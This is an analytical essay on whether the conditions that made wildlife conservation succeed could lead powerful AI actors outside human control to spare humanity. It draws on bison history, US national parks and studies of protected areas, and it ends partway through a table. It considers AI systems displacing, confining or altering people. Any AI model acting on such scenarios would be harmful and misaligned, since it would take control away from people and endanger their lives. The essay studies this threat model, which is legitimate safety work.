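# What made wildlife conservation succeed, and whether the same conditions could hold among AI systems

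## The conservation analogy and the argument built on it

Wildlife conservation is the protection of wild species and their habitats, mostly from the effects of human activity. Governments, charities and local communities create reserves, limit hunting and fishing, restore damaged land, remove invasive predators and breed rare animals for release. Its well-known successes include the recovery of the tiger, which people had the power to wipe out but did not. The number of wild tigers rose from about 3,200 in 2010 to roughly 5,700 by 2025, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), which cites the latest World Wildlife Fund (WWF) report.

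Some writers on artificial intelligence draw hope from cases like this one. Humans can destroy most other species but protect some of them, so these writers hope that AI systems much more powerful than humans might protect humans. The hope concerns AI actors, meaning AI systems or groups of them that control resources and make their own decisions about industry and land. It is relevant only if people do not stay firmly in control of every AI system.

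The entrepreneur Elon Musk has compared how AI might treat people to how people treat other primates, both as reassurance and as a warning. People could decide to hunt down every chimpanzee, he said in a television interview reported by Man of Many, but "we're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats." In July 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he added a reason: a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would find humanity more interesting than its absence. But in the interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans, once they were much smarter than other primates, pushed them into "a very small habitat", and that the same could happen to people.

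Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has made a related argument based on what he calls kindness, the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping weak agents get what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to lead to human extinction, reject the analogy as "a kind of wishful thinking" in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website.

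### Who stands for whom

The analogy puts AI actors in the place of people, and people in the place of wildlife. Human habitat, meaning the conditions on Earth that people need to live (sunlight, temperature, air, water, food and space), corresponds to a forest or a reef. Industry that AI actors run for their own purposes corresponds to farms, roads and dams. The analogy is imperfect because people are building the AI systems and can try to shape what those systems value, whereas wild animals had no part in designing humans.

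A powerful species can ruin a weaker one in two ways, one of which is deliberate killing. People who spray against malaria-carrying mosquitoes want them dead. Yudkowsky and Soares list these mosquitoes, which kill half a million children a year, among the species that people might prefer to eliminate.

The other is side-effect displacement, in which a species loses its habitat as a by-product of another's activity, with no intent to harm it. For example, Jan Freidinger of WWF's Czech branch says in ČT24's *Za padesát let zmizely tři čtvrtiny volně žijících obratlovců* (2026) that Czechia has lost 42 percent of its farmland birds since 1982. The farmers only wanted to grow crops, and the birds lived on the same land.

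Habitat loss and degradation is the threat to wildlife overall that researchers report most often, ahead of overexploitation (hunting, fishing and gathering more than a population can bear), according to Scripps News. The relevant danger to people is also displacement through loss of habitat. Many AI systems, each running its own factories, mines and power stations, could together make Earth too hot, dark or poisoned for people, even if none of them set out to kill anyone. A ban on killing people would not prevent this, just as a ban on shooting birds does not restore their habitat. Musk's remark about chimpanzees conflates the two dangers. He begins with people hunting chimpanzees down and ends with people protecting their habitats, and only the second half bears on displacement.

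### The argument in five premises

Protecting a habitat usually means giving up some gain from using it. In this argument, sparing a habitat means leaving it livable despite that gain. Economists call the value of the best forgone use the opportunity cost. Suppose a marsh would earn its owner 300 dollars a year as a maize field or 200 as pasture. The opportunity cost of leaving it a marsh is 300 dollars a year, not 500, because the owner could not have had both. Wardens' wages and fences are additional costs.

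The most familiar form of sparing is the protected area, land or sea that the law reserves for nature. Some are strict reserves that hardly anyone may enter, and others allow grazing, fishing or tourism. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a 2026 forum post, puts the share now under natural preserves at 18.43 percent (a second-hand figure). The international goal is 30 percent by 2030. The post comments on *AI 2040*, a scenario about advanced AI in which a robot economy moves most of its activity into space and conservation areas cover 99 percent of the world. It calls the scenario "a bit optimistic" and notes that nobody in it explains where all this conservation came from.

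That is the right thing to ask. Behind the bare comparison of people with tigers there is an argument with five premises, and each of them names a condition that people have credited with conservation's successes:

1. Sparing is cheap. The opportunity cost of leaving the habitat alone is small.
2. The powerful are rich enough not to miss that cost.
3. At least some of the powerful value what they spare.
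4. Those who care can get their way, against rivals who would rather use the habitat.
5. Rules can bind the rest, so that actors who do not care comply anyway.

If all five held among AI actors, people would have a fair chance of keeping a livable Earth even without any power to defend it. The conservation record is evidence that these conditions can occur together, at least among humans, but it is not enough by itself to establish whether they would occur together among AI actors.

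The argument depends more on the premise that someone values people than on the premises about resources. If sparing people takes few resources and AI actors are wealthy, then sparing them would use only a small share of what an AI actor owns. But an actor that places no value on people, and answers to nobody who does, has no reason to give up even that share. Strong concern for people can be enough even when sparing them takes a large share, so the argument could survive some evidence that it would take more resources than expected.

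Compliance may matter more among AI actors than it does in most nature reserves. A reserve can often survive one careless neighbour, but everyone shares a single atmosphere, so one sufficiently large AI actor that heated or darkened the planet would undo the benefit of all the others' restraint.

If a premise of the argument is false, the example of conservation gives no reason to expect people to survive. They might still survive, either because AI actors found them useful or because those actors never gained the power to wipe them out.

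### Whether conservation has succeeded

All of this assumes that conservation has succeeded, and the headline figures suggest it may not have. Monitored wildlife populations shrank by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022, according to WWF's 2026 Living Planet Report, which draws on 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. Scripps News notes that this does not mean there are 73 percent fewer animals. The figure is an average of changes across populations, about half of which are stable or growing, while steep falls among the rest lower the average. Still, Andrew Terry of the Zoological Society of London, which produces the index behind the figure, sees "no evidence yet" of a global recovery, as Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) reports.

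A falling trend does not show that protection fails, however. Judging that requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which *Money for Nothing?* (Ferraro and Pattanayak, 2006) describes as what would have happened without the intervention. If a reserve loses a fifth of its birds while similar land without protection loses half, the reserve has worked. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. Conservation Evidence's *Are we getting better at knowing what actually works in conservation?* ranks the study designs they use. Measuring a site only after the action is the weakest. Comparing it before and after is somewhat better, but the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. The best designs follow treated and untreated sites both before and after, or assign the treatment at random.

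Protected areas can rarely be assigned at random. Governments tend to put them in remote or politically convenient places, which creates what Mongabay's *Measuring what works in conservation* (2026) calls selection bias. A forest that loggers couldn't reach would probably have stayed standing without a law, so simply comparing it with accessible forest nearby attributes the effect of the terrain to the law.

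The broadest attempt to do this properly is *The positive impact of conservation action* by Langhammer, Bull and colleagues (*Science*, 2024). They narrowed more than 33,000 search results to 186 studies that tracked some measure of biodiversity over time, both with a conservation action and under a counterfactual of no action. Many studies measured several things, such as the numbers of several species, and the team counted each as a separate trial, for a total of 665.

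Where the data allowed, they calculated a yearly percentage change for each trial by subtracting the start value from the end value, dividing by the start value and the number of years, and multiplying by 100. A bird population that goes from 100 to 80 in five years changes by −4 percent a year. If the comparison population goes from 100 to 50 over the same period, it changes by −10 percent a year, and the trial counts as a slower decline.

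| Outcome compared with no action | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity improved, and did better than without action | 45.4% |
| Biodiversity declined, but more slowly | 20.6% |
| Biodiversity improved, but less than without action | 11.6% |
| Biodiversity declined, and did worse than without action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |

Conservation helped in two-thirds of trials and did worse than doing nothing in about a third. The University of Oxford's *First-of-its-kind study definitively shows that conservation actions are effective* describes some of the cases. On two Florida barrier islands, loggerhead turtles nested far more successfully once managers controlled predators. In the Congo Basin, deforestation was 74 percent lower in logging concessions with a forest management plan than in those without one. In the Brazilian Amazon, deforestation was 1.7 to 20 times higher outside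 reserves and Indigenous lands than inside them.

Failures were often unforeseen. Workers in India who pulled up an invasive alga broke it into pieces that spread elsewhere. Seahorses became scarcer in some marine reserves because the octopuses that eat them thrived there.

The selection problem applies to the Amazon comparison, since part of the gap may come from where the reserves lie. Langhammer and colleagues tried to limit this problem. When a study compared a protected area with several belts of surrounding land, they used the nearest belt because they expected it to be most like the reserve. But they also included simple before-and-after studies, and used the word "counterfactual" for controls of quite different quality. This mix is less worrying because the more rigorous designs showed larger effects than the weaker ones.

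The two-thirds figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. In the paper's supplement, the team warn that such "vote counting" can yield biased results, and they put more weight on effect sizes, which they calculate as the difference between the two rates of change divided by a measure of how much the rates vary. The average effect size was 3.24, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.95 to 3.52, far above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. But the team had only two time points per trial, so they could not observe the variation directly and estimated it from the rate of change and the sample size. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its magnitude.

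The same caution applies to the breakdown by type of action, which bears on the analogy. Control of invasive and other problem species had the largest effect, at 7.07, but killing rats on an island barely restricts human industry. Protected areas require people to leave land alone, which makes them the closest counterpart to AI actors sparing human habitat. Their effect was 1.41, the smallest of the four types with a clear positive result.

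The evidence is also narrow in time and place. The median study lasted 4.7 years, a short time for studying forests and even more so for judging lasting survival. Half the studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and few dealt with seas or rivers. The team searched only in English. They judged publication bias (the tendency of journals to prefer positive results) to be minimal, partly because it would take 1,280 additional trials with no effect to overturn their finding. They may have underestimated it, because the supplement also gives a rank-correlation test with a p-value of 0.004, which analysts commonly read as a sign of such bias.

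The most important limit of this result for the argument from conservation is its scope. The team studied places where somebody had already decided to act. They left out the root causes of biodiversity loss and what they call enabling conditions, and they list laws and policies against habitat loss among the gaps in their data. Their result therefore supports the claim that protection usually works once people undertake it, but it does not explain why they undertook it, which is what the five premises are about. Every trial in the sample began after someone had decided to protect, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of the chance that AI actors would spare people.

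Counts of whole species show that protection falls well short of the losses. In *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 67,217 animal species on the Red List, the standard international register of extinction risk. Six times as many species had deteriorated in status as had improved, and very few had fully recovered. Almost all the species that improved had some conservation action in place. This alone is weak evidence that the actions caused the improvement, because more than half of all the species had some action on record, usually only that their range may overlap a protected area.

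Assessors' judgements of why each species changed category provide a better test. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reports 928 genuine changes of category among land vertebrates between 1980 and 2008, meaning changes in the species' situation and not just in what scientists knew about it. Only 68 were improvements, and all but four of those resulted from conservation action. Without those improvements, the rate of deterioration would have been at least a fifth greater. For both birds and mammals, conservation prevented roughly 15 percent of the decline in the index that tracks extinction risk. The true share is probably higher, because the method doesn't count species that protection only kept from getting worse. Even so, most of the decline still happened, and species at risk very rarely improved unless people set out to help them.

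## What conservation saves: species, populations and individual lives

The Red List counts species, so it can record a success even after nearly all of a species' members have died. One update of the list recorded recoveries for 26 species, including the European bison, and declared 31 others extinct, according to Discover Wildlife's *European bison sees conservation success, yet 31 other species declared Extinct*. The bison's recovery is still modest. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the list, found only eight subpopulations above the minimum viable size (roughly, the number a population needs to last), with 2,518 mature animals in total (IUCN, 2023).

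Counting species makes sense for wildlife, because a species can recover from a fall in numbers but not from extinction. It is a poor measure for people who hope to be spared. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares' website, the number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. The same percentage fall among people would leave about 1.6 billion alive. It would be the worst event in human history, but it would not endanger humans as a species.

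### The American bison

The gap between the two ways of counting is much wider for the American bison. North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century, according to the economist M. Scott Taylor's *Buffalo Hunt* (2011). Settlers took more than a hundred years to remove the herds east of the Mississippi, by clearing habitat and hunting for food. About 10 to 15 million bison remained around 1865, and hunters killed almost all of them in little more than a decade. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison were left in the Great Plains states. The National Park Service's *History & Status of Bison Health* reports that the total number of plains bison, wherever they lived, fell to around 1,000 at its lowest.

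Bison are no longer threatened with extinction, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which reports 20,500 plains bison in conservation herds and 420,000 in commercial ones. The conservation figure is old and matches the 2008 count in *Status Review and Conservation Initiatives for American Bison* (Aune and Ellison, 2010), which found 61 such herds. The National Park Service reports 31,000 bison managed for conservation and about 360,000 raised as livestock. By either agency's figures, more than 90 percent of living bison are livestock. The total number of bison is less than 2 percent of the sixteenth-century population, and the number in conservation herds is about 0.1 percent of it.

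If humans declined in the same proportion as the bison, roughly 300,000 of eight billion people would be left. A recovery like the bison's would bring the number back to between 100 and 150 million after a century or more, with most of them kept as livestock.

### Why the herds collapsed so fast

Taylor argues that three conditions were together necessary and sufficient for the slaughter to happen so fast. First, nobody owned the wild herds and no rule limited the kill, which economists call open access. Second, in 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather for boot soles and machine belts. Third, the price of a hide barely changed with the number that hunters brought in.

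His model begins with a labourer who can either hunt or work for a wage, *w*. A hunter with skill *α* kills *αS* animals per period from a herd of size *S*. At a price *p* per animal he earns *pαS*, and he hunts as long as this is at least *w*. The smallest herd worth hunting is therefore *w* divided by both the price and the skill of the best hunter. A higher price draws in less skilled hunters and makes a much smaller herd worth hunting.

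Suppose a cowhand earns 50 dollars a month and could kill 100 bison a month from a full-sized herd. If each bison is worth 40 cents to him, hunting pays 40 dollars a month and he stays with the cattle. At 3 dollars each, hunting pays 300 dollars, and he hunts until the herd has shrunk to a sixth of its full size. If the large supply of hides had pushed the price back down to 40 cents, he would have quit while most of the herd was still alive. In the model, hunting stops before the last animal dies, because eventually even the best hunter can earn more elsewhere. The species dies out only if the remaining herd is too small to keep breeding.

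A purely domestic market would probably have produced such a fall in price. But bison hides competed with cattle hides on a world market, and even in 1875, the peak year, they made up only 3 to 4 percent of world hide exports. The price also didn't rise when the herds were nearly gone, so owners and governments got no signal of scarcity from it. Taylor estimates that hunters received between $2.12 and $2.94 a hide in every year from 1871 to 1885. He filled gaps in this series with a general index of leather prices, which a shortage of bison would hardly affect, so the series is weaker evidence than it looks. The price of bison sole leather did move closely with that of cattle leather, which gives his estimates some support, but he had only 36 months of data for that comparison.

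No one recorded how many bison were killed, so Taylor took American hide exports and subtracted an estimate of the cattle hides among them. That left about six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, which implies almost nine million dead animals. He checked this against import records abroad. The American share of raw hides entering Britain and France rose by about five percentage points, from almost nothing, while hunters were destroying the southern herd. Canada, where tanners had no known method for bison hides, saw no such jump.

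The US government did not act to stop the slaughter of the bison. In 1874 President Grant let a bill to limit the killing lapse after both houses of Congress had passed it. His interior secretary, Columbus Delano, had written that he would not "seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make the Indians more dependent on farming. There is less evidence for older accounts that blame the railways or the US Army. The Union Pacific had crossed bison country four or five years before the slaughter began, and nobody has found secret orders to exterminate the herds.

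Taylor calls his case "largely circumstantial". It is most convincing as an explanation of how quickly the animals disappeared from the American Plains. The smaller Canadian herd was gone by 1879 after decades of hunting for meat and winter robes, with no comparable boom in hides, so a herd can disappear more slowly without his three conditions.

This history is a problem for the premise that sparing is cheap. Farms covered less than 1 percent of the Plains in 1860, so leaving the land to the bison would have cost very little, but that did not protect them once an invention on another continent made their skins valuable. The comparison is limited because the bison were killed for their skins, whereas the danger to people considered here is a by-product of industry. But the economics could be similar if AI actors found a new use for something people need to live, such as fresh water, and sold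 the output into a market so large that scarcity on Earth hardly affected the price.

### A few ranchers and one park

Several ranchers caught bison in the 1870s and 1880s and bred them. Taylor thinks these private herds "probably saved the buffalo from extinction" until federal legislation arrived in the mid-1890s. One rancher, Charles Goodnight of Texas, took in remnants of the southern herd, and his animals became one of the five foundation herds from which almost all bison today descend. The only plains bison still living wild were in Yellowstone National Park, according to *Genomic evaluation of hybridization in historic and modern North American Bison*.

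*Genetic Analysis of the Henry Mountains Bison Herd* (Ranglack, Dobson and colleagues, 2015) describes how surplus animals from the growing private bison herds were used to start public ones. The National Bison Range in Montana began in 1909 with 40 animals. Of these, 36 came from a single private herd, according to the figures in *Genetic variation of the mitochondrial DNA control region across plains bison herds*.

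The bison's survival therefore depended on a handful of owners, some of whom saw the animals only as a valuable resource. Even people who cared about the species did not always put living animals first. In 1886 William Hornaday, the Smithsonian's chief taxidermist, went west to shoot and stuff a group of bison for posterity while some remained. He needed two expeditions and the help of professional hunters to find enough. He later became the first head of the American Bison Society.

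The conservation lag, meaning the time between the start of serious damage and effective protection, was more than twenty years on the Plains. The hunters had finished within about the first thirteen. Bison live for 18 to 22 years, according to Defenders of Wildlife, so none alive at the height of the slaughter would have survived until the reserves of 1909.

### Five outcomes that count as preservation

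A species that still exists may be living in very different conditions, and conservationists could describe any of the following as preservation.

| Outcome | Among bison | Human counterpart | Would people call it being spared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact wild range | The herds of the sixteenth century | People keep the whole livable Earth and run their own affairs | Yes |
| Reduced range | Herds roaming a small part of their old land | People keep some regions and govern themselves there | Only if there is room for everyone now alive |
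| Managed herds with culling | Managers kill surplus animals to hold a herd to a set size | An outside power decides how many people may live, and which ones | No |
| Captivity | Ranch and zoo animals | People have food and shelter but cannot leave | No, though many would prefer it to death |
| Survival in altered form | Bison with cattle genes | Someone changes people's bodies or minds, or keeps only digital copies | Only if they freely chose it |

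No bison herd has an intact range today. The US Department of the Interior supports 19 herds on 4.6 million acres, according to the National Park Service's *Keeping Bison Wild and Healthy*. That is about a quarter of one percent of the almost three million square miles where bison once ranged.

A reduced range would also be harder to arrange for people than for bison. A fence can separate a herd from neighbouring farms, but a human region would still share its air with the rest of the planet. Unless AI actors everywhere avoided making that air unbreathable, people there would have to live in sealed habitats, which would be close to captivity.

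Wildlife managers can save a species while culling some of its members, and they may cull for the good of the herd. Sparing people rules out culling, because each person has a life to lose and the survival of the others does not make up for it. Comfortable captivity is a harder case. Some people might accept it as better than death, but people who hope for protection have a much higher standard in mind.

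Crossbreeding with cattle has affected more bison herds than biologists used to think. Ranchers crossed many of the surviving bison with cattle. In 2015, Ranglack and colleagues described the Yellowstone and Wind Cave herds as apparently free of detectable cattle ancestry. A later study compared whole genomes from nineteen modern and six historical bison and found signs of recent crossing in animals from both parks. The Fish and Wildlife Service says that most herds, and perhaps all, carry a low level of cattle genes, but it still counts the animals as plains bison.

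These differences matter for the first premise of the argument because an AI actor could use few resources to preserve humanity without sparing people in any sense they would accept. Keeping a small captive population, or a store of digital minds, would probably take fewer resources than keeping Earth livable.

### Whether a preserving AI would alter people

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to want to preserve the world it came into. Their secondary objection is that even if it did, there would be a real danger of it altering what it preserved. They argue that the human wish to preserve nature is mixed with other values, which is why people favour animals they find attractive. Those values would also affect what people did to the animals they kept. Jewel wasps, screwworm flies and botflies lay their eggs in living hosts, and the larvae eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest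 that people with sufficiently advanced technology might engineer these insects to anaesthetise the host or to lay their eggs in plants. An AI's wish to preserve would also be mixed with its other values. It might find some human states of mind as abhorrent as people find the screwworm, and so produce a new kind of human without loneliness, or without music.

Current conservation law gives this argument little support. Laws on endangered species typically forbid people to kill, capture or harm the animals but do not require anyone to improve them, so a protected predator may go on killing as painfully as before. Some dangerous species are exempt (the US Endangered Species Act leaves out insect pests that pose an overwhelming risk to people), but an exemption only removes protection and does not alter the animal. The Interior Department even treats alteration as damage. It defines a wild bison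 partly by low levels of cattle ancestry and by exposure to "some of the forces of natural selection, including competition for breeding opportunities."

Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about the limits of technology, but the people who wrote these laws had no means of redesigning a wasp, so their restraint is weak evidence. Bison are a better test because people could crossbreed them with cattle. Commercial ranchers did so, while agencies that wanted bison for their own sake have tried to limit the resulting cattle ancestry. What happened to the animals depended on what their keepers wanted them for, and the same would presumably be true of people kept by an AI. The argument about parasites therefore shows that an AI that preserved people might alter them, but not that it probably would.

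Protecting people exactly as they are would not be safe either. An AI that applied the Interior Department's standard to humans would leave disease in place as a force of natural selection and might regard medicine as contamination. People change themselves all the time and would want to keep doing so. They would object to someone else making the decision for them, and an AI could do that as easily by forbidding change as by imposing it.

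### The people whom parks removed

Early American national parks did something like this to people. According to the historian Mark Spence's *Dispossessing the Wilderness* (1996), American Indians had used or inhabited every area that later became a national park. At Yellowstone, Superintendent Philetus Norris negotiated agreements in 1880 under which two Indian groups promised to stay away. He also spread a story that Indians had always avoided the area because they feared the geysers, although he knew that several tribes used it. At Glacier, the Blackfeet had kept their right to use the mountains under an 1895 agreement. After Congress created the park in 1910, officials excluded them from the backcountry while using them in tourist promotions and entertainments.

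The Yosemite Indians stayed much longer, because the hotels needed their labour and the visitors liked to see them. In the late 1880s their headmen petitioned Congress, complaining that white people's livestock was destroying the plants their people ate and asking for a million dollars in exchange for their claim to the valley. A white sympathizer probably wrote the text, but 52 Indians put their marks to it, and Congress did not reply.

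Officials then began to make the residents match an image of Indians. From 1916 the park held Indian Field Days, and in 1925 it paid women $2.50 each to appear in buckskin dresses, which were not part of their Miwok culture. When Harry Johnson tried to extend his house, officials stopped him because the additions lacked "the proper architectural lines". In 1930 Superintendent C. G. Thomson wrote that driving the Indians out would be comparable to losing the deer from the park's animal exhibit.

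Thomson wanted the community dispersed, but he expected "a storm of criticism" if he evicted everyone at once, so he chose a slower method. From 1931 the residents moved into a new village of tiny cabins, some of which housed six to eight people. The residents paid rent, needed a job in the park to stay, and lost their place when they retired. As with a managed herd, though without the killing, an outside authority set the numbers, decided who belonged and expelled those who misbehaved. The village started with 66 people, and its population had halved by the 1940s.

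The painter George Catlin once imagined a park that would protect Indians along with elk and buffalo. Spence, quoted in Collectors Weekly's *From Yosemite to Bears Ears, Erasing Native Americans From U.S. National Parks*, calls the idea a "monstrous combination of outdoor museum, human zoo, and wild animal park."

Yosemite came close to meeting the first three premises of the argument from conservation. Letting a few dozen people stay cost the park little, the government could afford it, and officials placed some value on having them there. The residents lost their home anyway, because officials valued them as part of a scene and gave little weight to the residents' own plans. For people to be spared, AI actors would have to value humans as people who make their own decisions, which is a stronger condition than wanting humans to exist.

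Yellowstone illustrates a different danger, because its protectors cared about the land and came to see the people who used it as a threat to the wildlife. An AI system that cared about Earth's forests and reefs could come to see humanity the same way, with more justification, given the damage people have done to both.

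## Cheap land: why protected areas are where they are

Congress first protected Yosemite in 1864, when it set aside the valley and four square miles of giant trees as a public park. Senator John Conness of California opened the debate by saying that the land was "for all public purposes worthless", although it held some of the greatest wonders of the world. In a 1979 book, now online as the National Park Service's *National Parks*, the historian Alfred Runte used speeches like this one to argue that Congress approved the early parks because its members thought the land had no value for farming, grazing, mining or timber.

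If Runte is right, the people who voted for the best-known American parks thought they were giving up almost nothing. That would support the premise that cheapness matters, but the parks would be weak evidence of what the same people would have done at a higher price.

### The worthless-lands thesis

The debate over Yellowstone in 1872 is Runte's fullest example. Ferdinand Hayden, a government geologist who had led an expedition there, advised Congress that the area was too high and cold for crops or cattle and that its volcanic rock probably held no valuable minerals. Supporters repeated his points in both chambers. Senator George Edmunds said that a park would do "no harm to the material interests of the people". Only Senator Cornelius Cole made a serious rebuttal, asking why land that nobody could occupy needed protection from occupation. Senator Lyman Trumbull replied that somebody might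 block the only path to the geysers and charge visitors a toll.

Trumbull also pointed out that Congress could repeal the law later "if it is in anybody's way". Unlike the earlier Yosemite act, the Yellowstone act did not promise permanent protection. Runte thinks Congress made Yellowstone so large less out of generosity than because it did not know whether explorers had found all the geysers and canyons. With better maps, it would probably have drawn a smaller park.

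Campaigners learned to argue in the same way. John Muir, the naturalist who wanted a much larger park around Yosemite Valley, wrote to an ally in 1890 that its granite watershed would "never be valuable for agriculture". Congress reserved more than 1,500 square miles that year, including some timber, pasture and mineral claims. In 1905 it removed 542 square miles, a third of the original park, and reopened them to industry. It added 113 square miles elsewhere that surveyors had already found to be high, rugged and of little use.

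In *National Parks: Worthless Lands or Competing Land Values?* (1983), Richard Sellars objected that Runte had defined both "national parks" and "worthless" too narrowly. Only about 15 percent of the sites in the national park system were called national parks. The others included very expensive property, such as a historic building on Wall Street and 36 acres of downtown Philadelphia. Runte also treated land as valuable only for farming and extraction, although railway companies saw from the start that scenery could make money. The Great Northern Railway, for example, promoted Glacier National Park because the railway could carry nearly all the tourists.

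Sellars also pointed out that conservationists had defeated plans for an airport near the Everglades and for dams at Echo Park, Marble Canyon and the Grand Canyon, even though supporters of the dams had promised economic benefits to large regions. He considered the speeches about worthless land a "rhetorical ploy" that Runte had taken at face value.

In the preface to his book's second edition, Runte answered that "worthless" was Congress's own word and consistently meant that the land lacked natural resources of known commercial value. Congress used it to reassure miners, loggers and ranchers, not hotel owners. If the speeches were a trick, he argued, the need for a trick would show that economic opposition was serious. He also pointed to what Congress did when it found it had misjudged the land, as in 1905.

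Runte's argument about the speeches is stronger, because under either interpretation a park that looked expensive would have been harder to pass. Tourism is also less of a problem for him than Sellars supposed, because tourists pay to see the scenery intact, and their money reduces the net cost of preserving it. The Wall Street site is expensive per acre but covers less than half an acre, so the total cost was modest.

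However, Runte's claim that parks must "remain worthless to survive" is false as a general rule, because the places where dams were defeated survived after engineers had found a use for them. None of Sellars's objections refutes the weaker claim that low expected value made parks much easier to create.

### Hetch Hetchy

The best-known case of park land that turned out to be valuable is Hetch Hetchy, another valley in Yosemite National Park. San Francisco wanted to dam it for drinking water. Because the valley was in a national park, the city needed the consent of Congress, which considered the matter from 1908 to 1913 (Fanelli 2022, *How a Dam Paved the Way for the National Park Service*).

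People all over the country objected to the Hetch Hetchy dam. Muir urged the public to ask Congress to reject the bill, and another opponent, Isaac Branson, argued that the city had no urgent or even reasonable need for the valley. Branson was disputing the opportunity cost of leaving the valley alone. If San Francisco could get its water elsewhere at a similar price, sparing Hetch Hetchy would cost the city little. The dam's supporters included women's clubs in San Francisco, the San Francisco Examiner and a labour union in Maine.

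The House passed the bill in September 1913 by 183 votes to 43, with 194 members not voting. The Senate passed it in December by 43 to 25, and President Woodrow Wilson signed it. The valley now lies under 300 feet of water, and the reservoir helps supply 2.6 million people, according to the National Park Service's *Remember Hetch Hetchy*.

When Congress protected the valley in 1890, the park bills passed with little public attention. In 1913 the valley was just as beautiful and had many more vocal defenders. The main difference was that a large city now wanted it for something else.

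Fanelli credits public anger over the dam with helping to produce the 1916 law that created the National Park Service and required it to leave parks "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations". The defeat strengthened the protection of other parks but did nothing for Hetch Hetchy. A similar sequence would be little comfort to inhabitants who lost the only place they had.

### Where the world's protected areas are

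Runte's evidence comes from one legislature, and much of it from what politicians said. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested the same idea with maps. They took the 147 countries that had at least 100 square kilometres of protected land and divided each into squares of one kilometre by one kilometre. For each country they then fitted a probit model, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimates the chance that a given square lies in a protected area:

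P(protected) = Φ(a + b₁ × slope + b₂ × elevation + b₃ × distance to roads + b₄ × distance to cities + b₅ × unsuitability for farming + b₆ × species richness)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive b₁ means that steeper squares are more likely to be in a reserve, with the other features equal. If a country's reserves were a fair sample of its land, none of the six features would help predict where the reserves are.

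For each feature, Joppa and Pfaff counted the countries in which it had a statistically significant effect in each direction. They then did the same within protected land to compare strict reserves with the rest. They defined strict reserves as those in categories I and II of the six used by the International Union for Conservation of Nature. These two categories include wilderness areas and national parks.

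| Feature of the land | Countries where protection is more likely as it increases | Countries where protection is less likely | Countries where strict protection is more likely as it increases | Countries where strict protection is less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 107 | 25 | 67 | 28 |
| Elevation | 88 | 52 | 64 | 32 |
| Distance to roads | 108 | 26 | 63 | 38 |
| Distance to cities | 107 | 33 | 60 | 39 |
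| Unsuitability for farming | 76 | 56 | 53 | 46 |
| Species richness | 50 | 80 | 43 | 45 |

Most countries have put their reserves on high, steep land far from roads and cities, and their strictest reserves on the highest, steepest and most remote part of it. Without a worldwide tendency, countries would split about evenly in each direction on slope, elevation and distance, but the actual split is much too uneven for chance to explain. Countries that favoured land with fewer species also outnumber those that favoured land with more.

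The result for farmland is weak. A split at least as uneven as 76 to 56 would occur by chance about one time in ten, and Joppa and Pfaff did not treat it as significant. But the model includes all six features together, so b₅ measures only what farming suitability adds after accounting for slope, elevation and remoteness. Steep, remote land is often poor farmland too, so the other rows of the table may already reflect much of the tendency to avoid good farmland. The weak result is therefore not good evidence that governments have been willing to give up productive land.

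These counts show the direction of the bias but not its size. With thousands of squares per country, even a slight bias can be statistically significant. To measure the size, Joppa and Pfaff used each country's model to predict every square's chance of protection. Averaged over countries, the predicted chance was 24 percent for squares inside reserves and 8 percent for squares outside. In the median country the ratio was three to one. Between strict and less strict reserves it was only 1.3 to one, so strict reserves are more remote by a fairly small margin.

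Some networks are exceptions. The National Wildlife Refuge System in the United States, for example, favours low, productive land because its managers look for places where birds breed. In a check they describe as exploratory, Joppa and Pfaff found no sign that the bias depended on a country's population, population density or gross domestic product, so richer countries did not appear to have chosen more expensive land.

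### Newer reserves

Joppa and Pfaff used a 2007 database, and protected land has expanded since. They noted that much of the recent growth had come in the less strict categories of protection, which lie somewhat nearer to roads and cities. Newer reserves could therefore be a little less remote than older ones.

*Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* (Negret, Rincon-Parra and colleagues, 2026) uses an index of human pressure that combines population, land use, buildings, roads and night-time lights on a scale from 0 to 64. In 2020 strict reserves averaged 0.52 and the less strict categories 1.27, against a world average of 6.06. "Other effective area-based conservation measures", a newer category for places that help wildlife without being formal protected areas, averaged 1.39.

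A few very large, nearly empty sites lower these averages. When each site counts equally, 43 percent of protected areas and 69 percent of the newer sites had more than half their area under high human pressure. Many reserves are therefore in busy places, even though most of the conserved area is not.

The index doesn't show whether governments still avoid farmland when they choose new sites. Pressure inside a reserve may be low because the reserve keeps farmers out, and the comparison covers only countries that have reported sites in the newer category. However, Negret and colleagues still say that protected areas tend to lie where people are less likely to clear the land, and they designed their study to correct for this.

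Later American parks fit the older pattern, according to Runte. When Congress enlarged Redwood National Park in 1978, loggers had already felled most of the trees on the land it added. He thinks that even in Alaska, where space was abundant, Congress took care to include only the more marginal land.

### How matching works

To reduce the selection bias that remote siting creates, researchers use statistical matching, which compares protected land with unprotected land of the same kind.

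Suppose a country has 100 protected squares of land, 80 of them steep and remote and 20 flat and near a road. It also has 500 unprotected squares, 100 of them remote and 400 near a road. Twenty years later, researchers count how many squares people have cleared.

| | Steep and remote | Flat and near a road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 4 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 9 of 100 |
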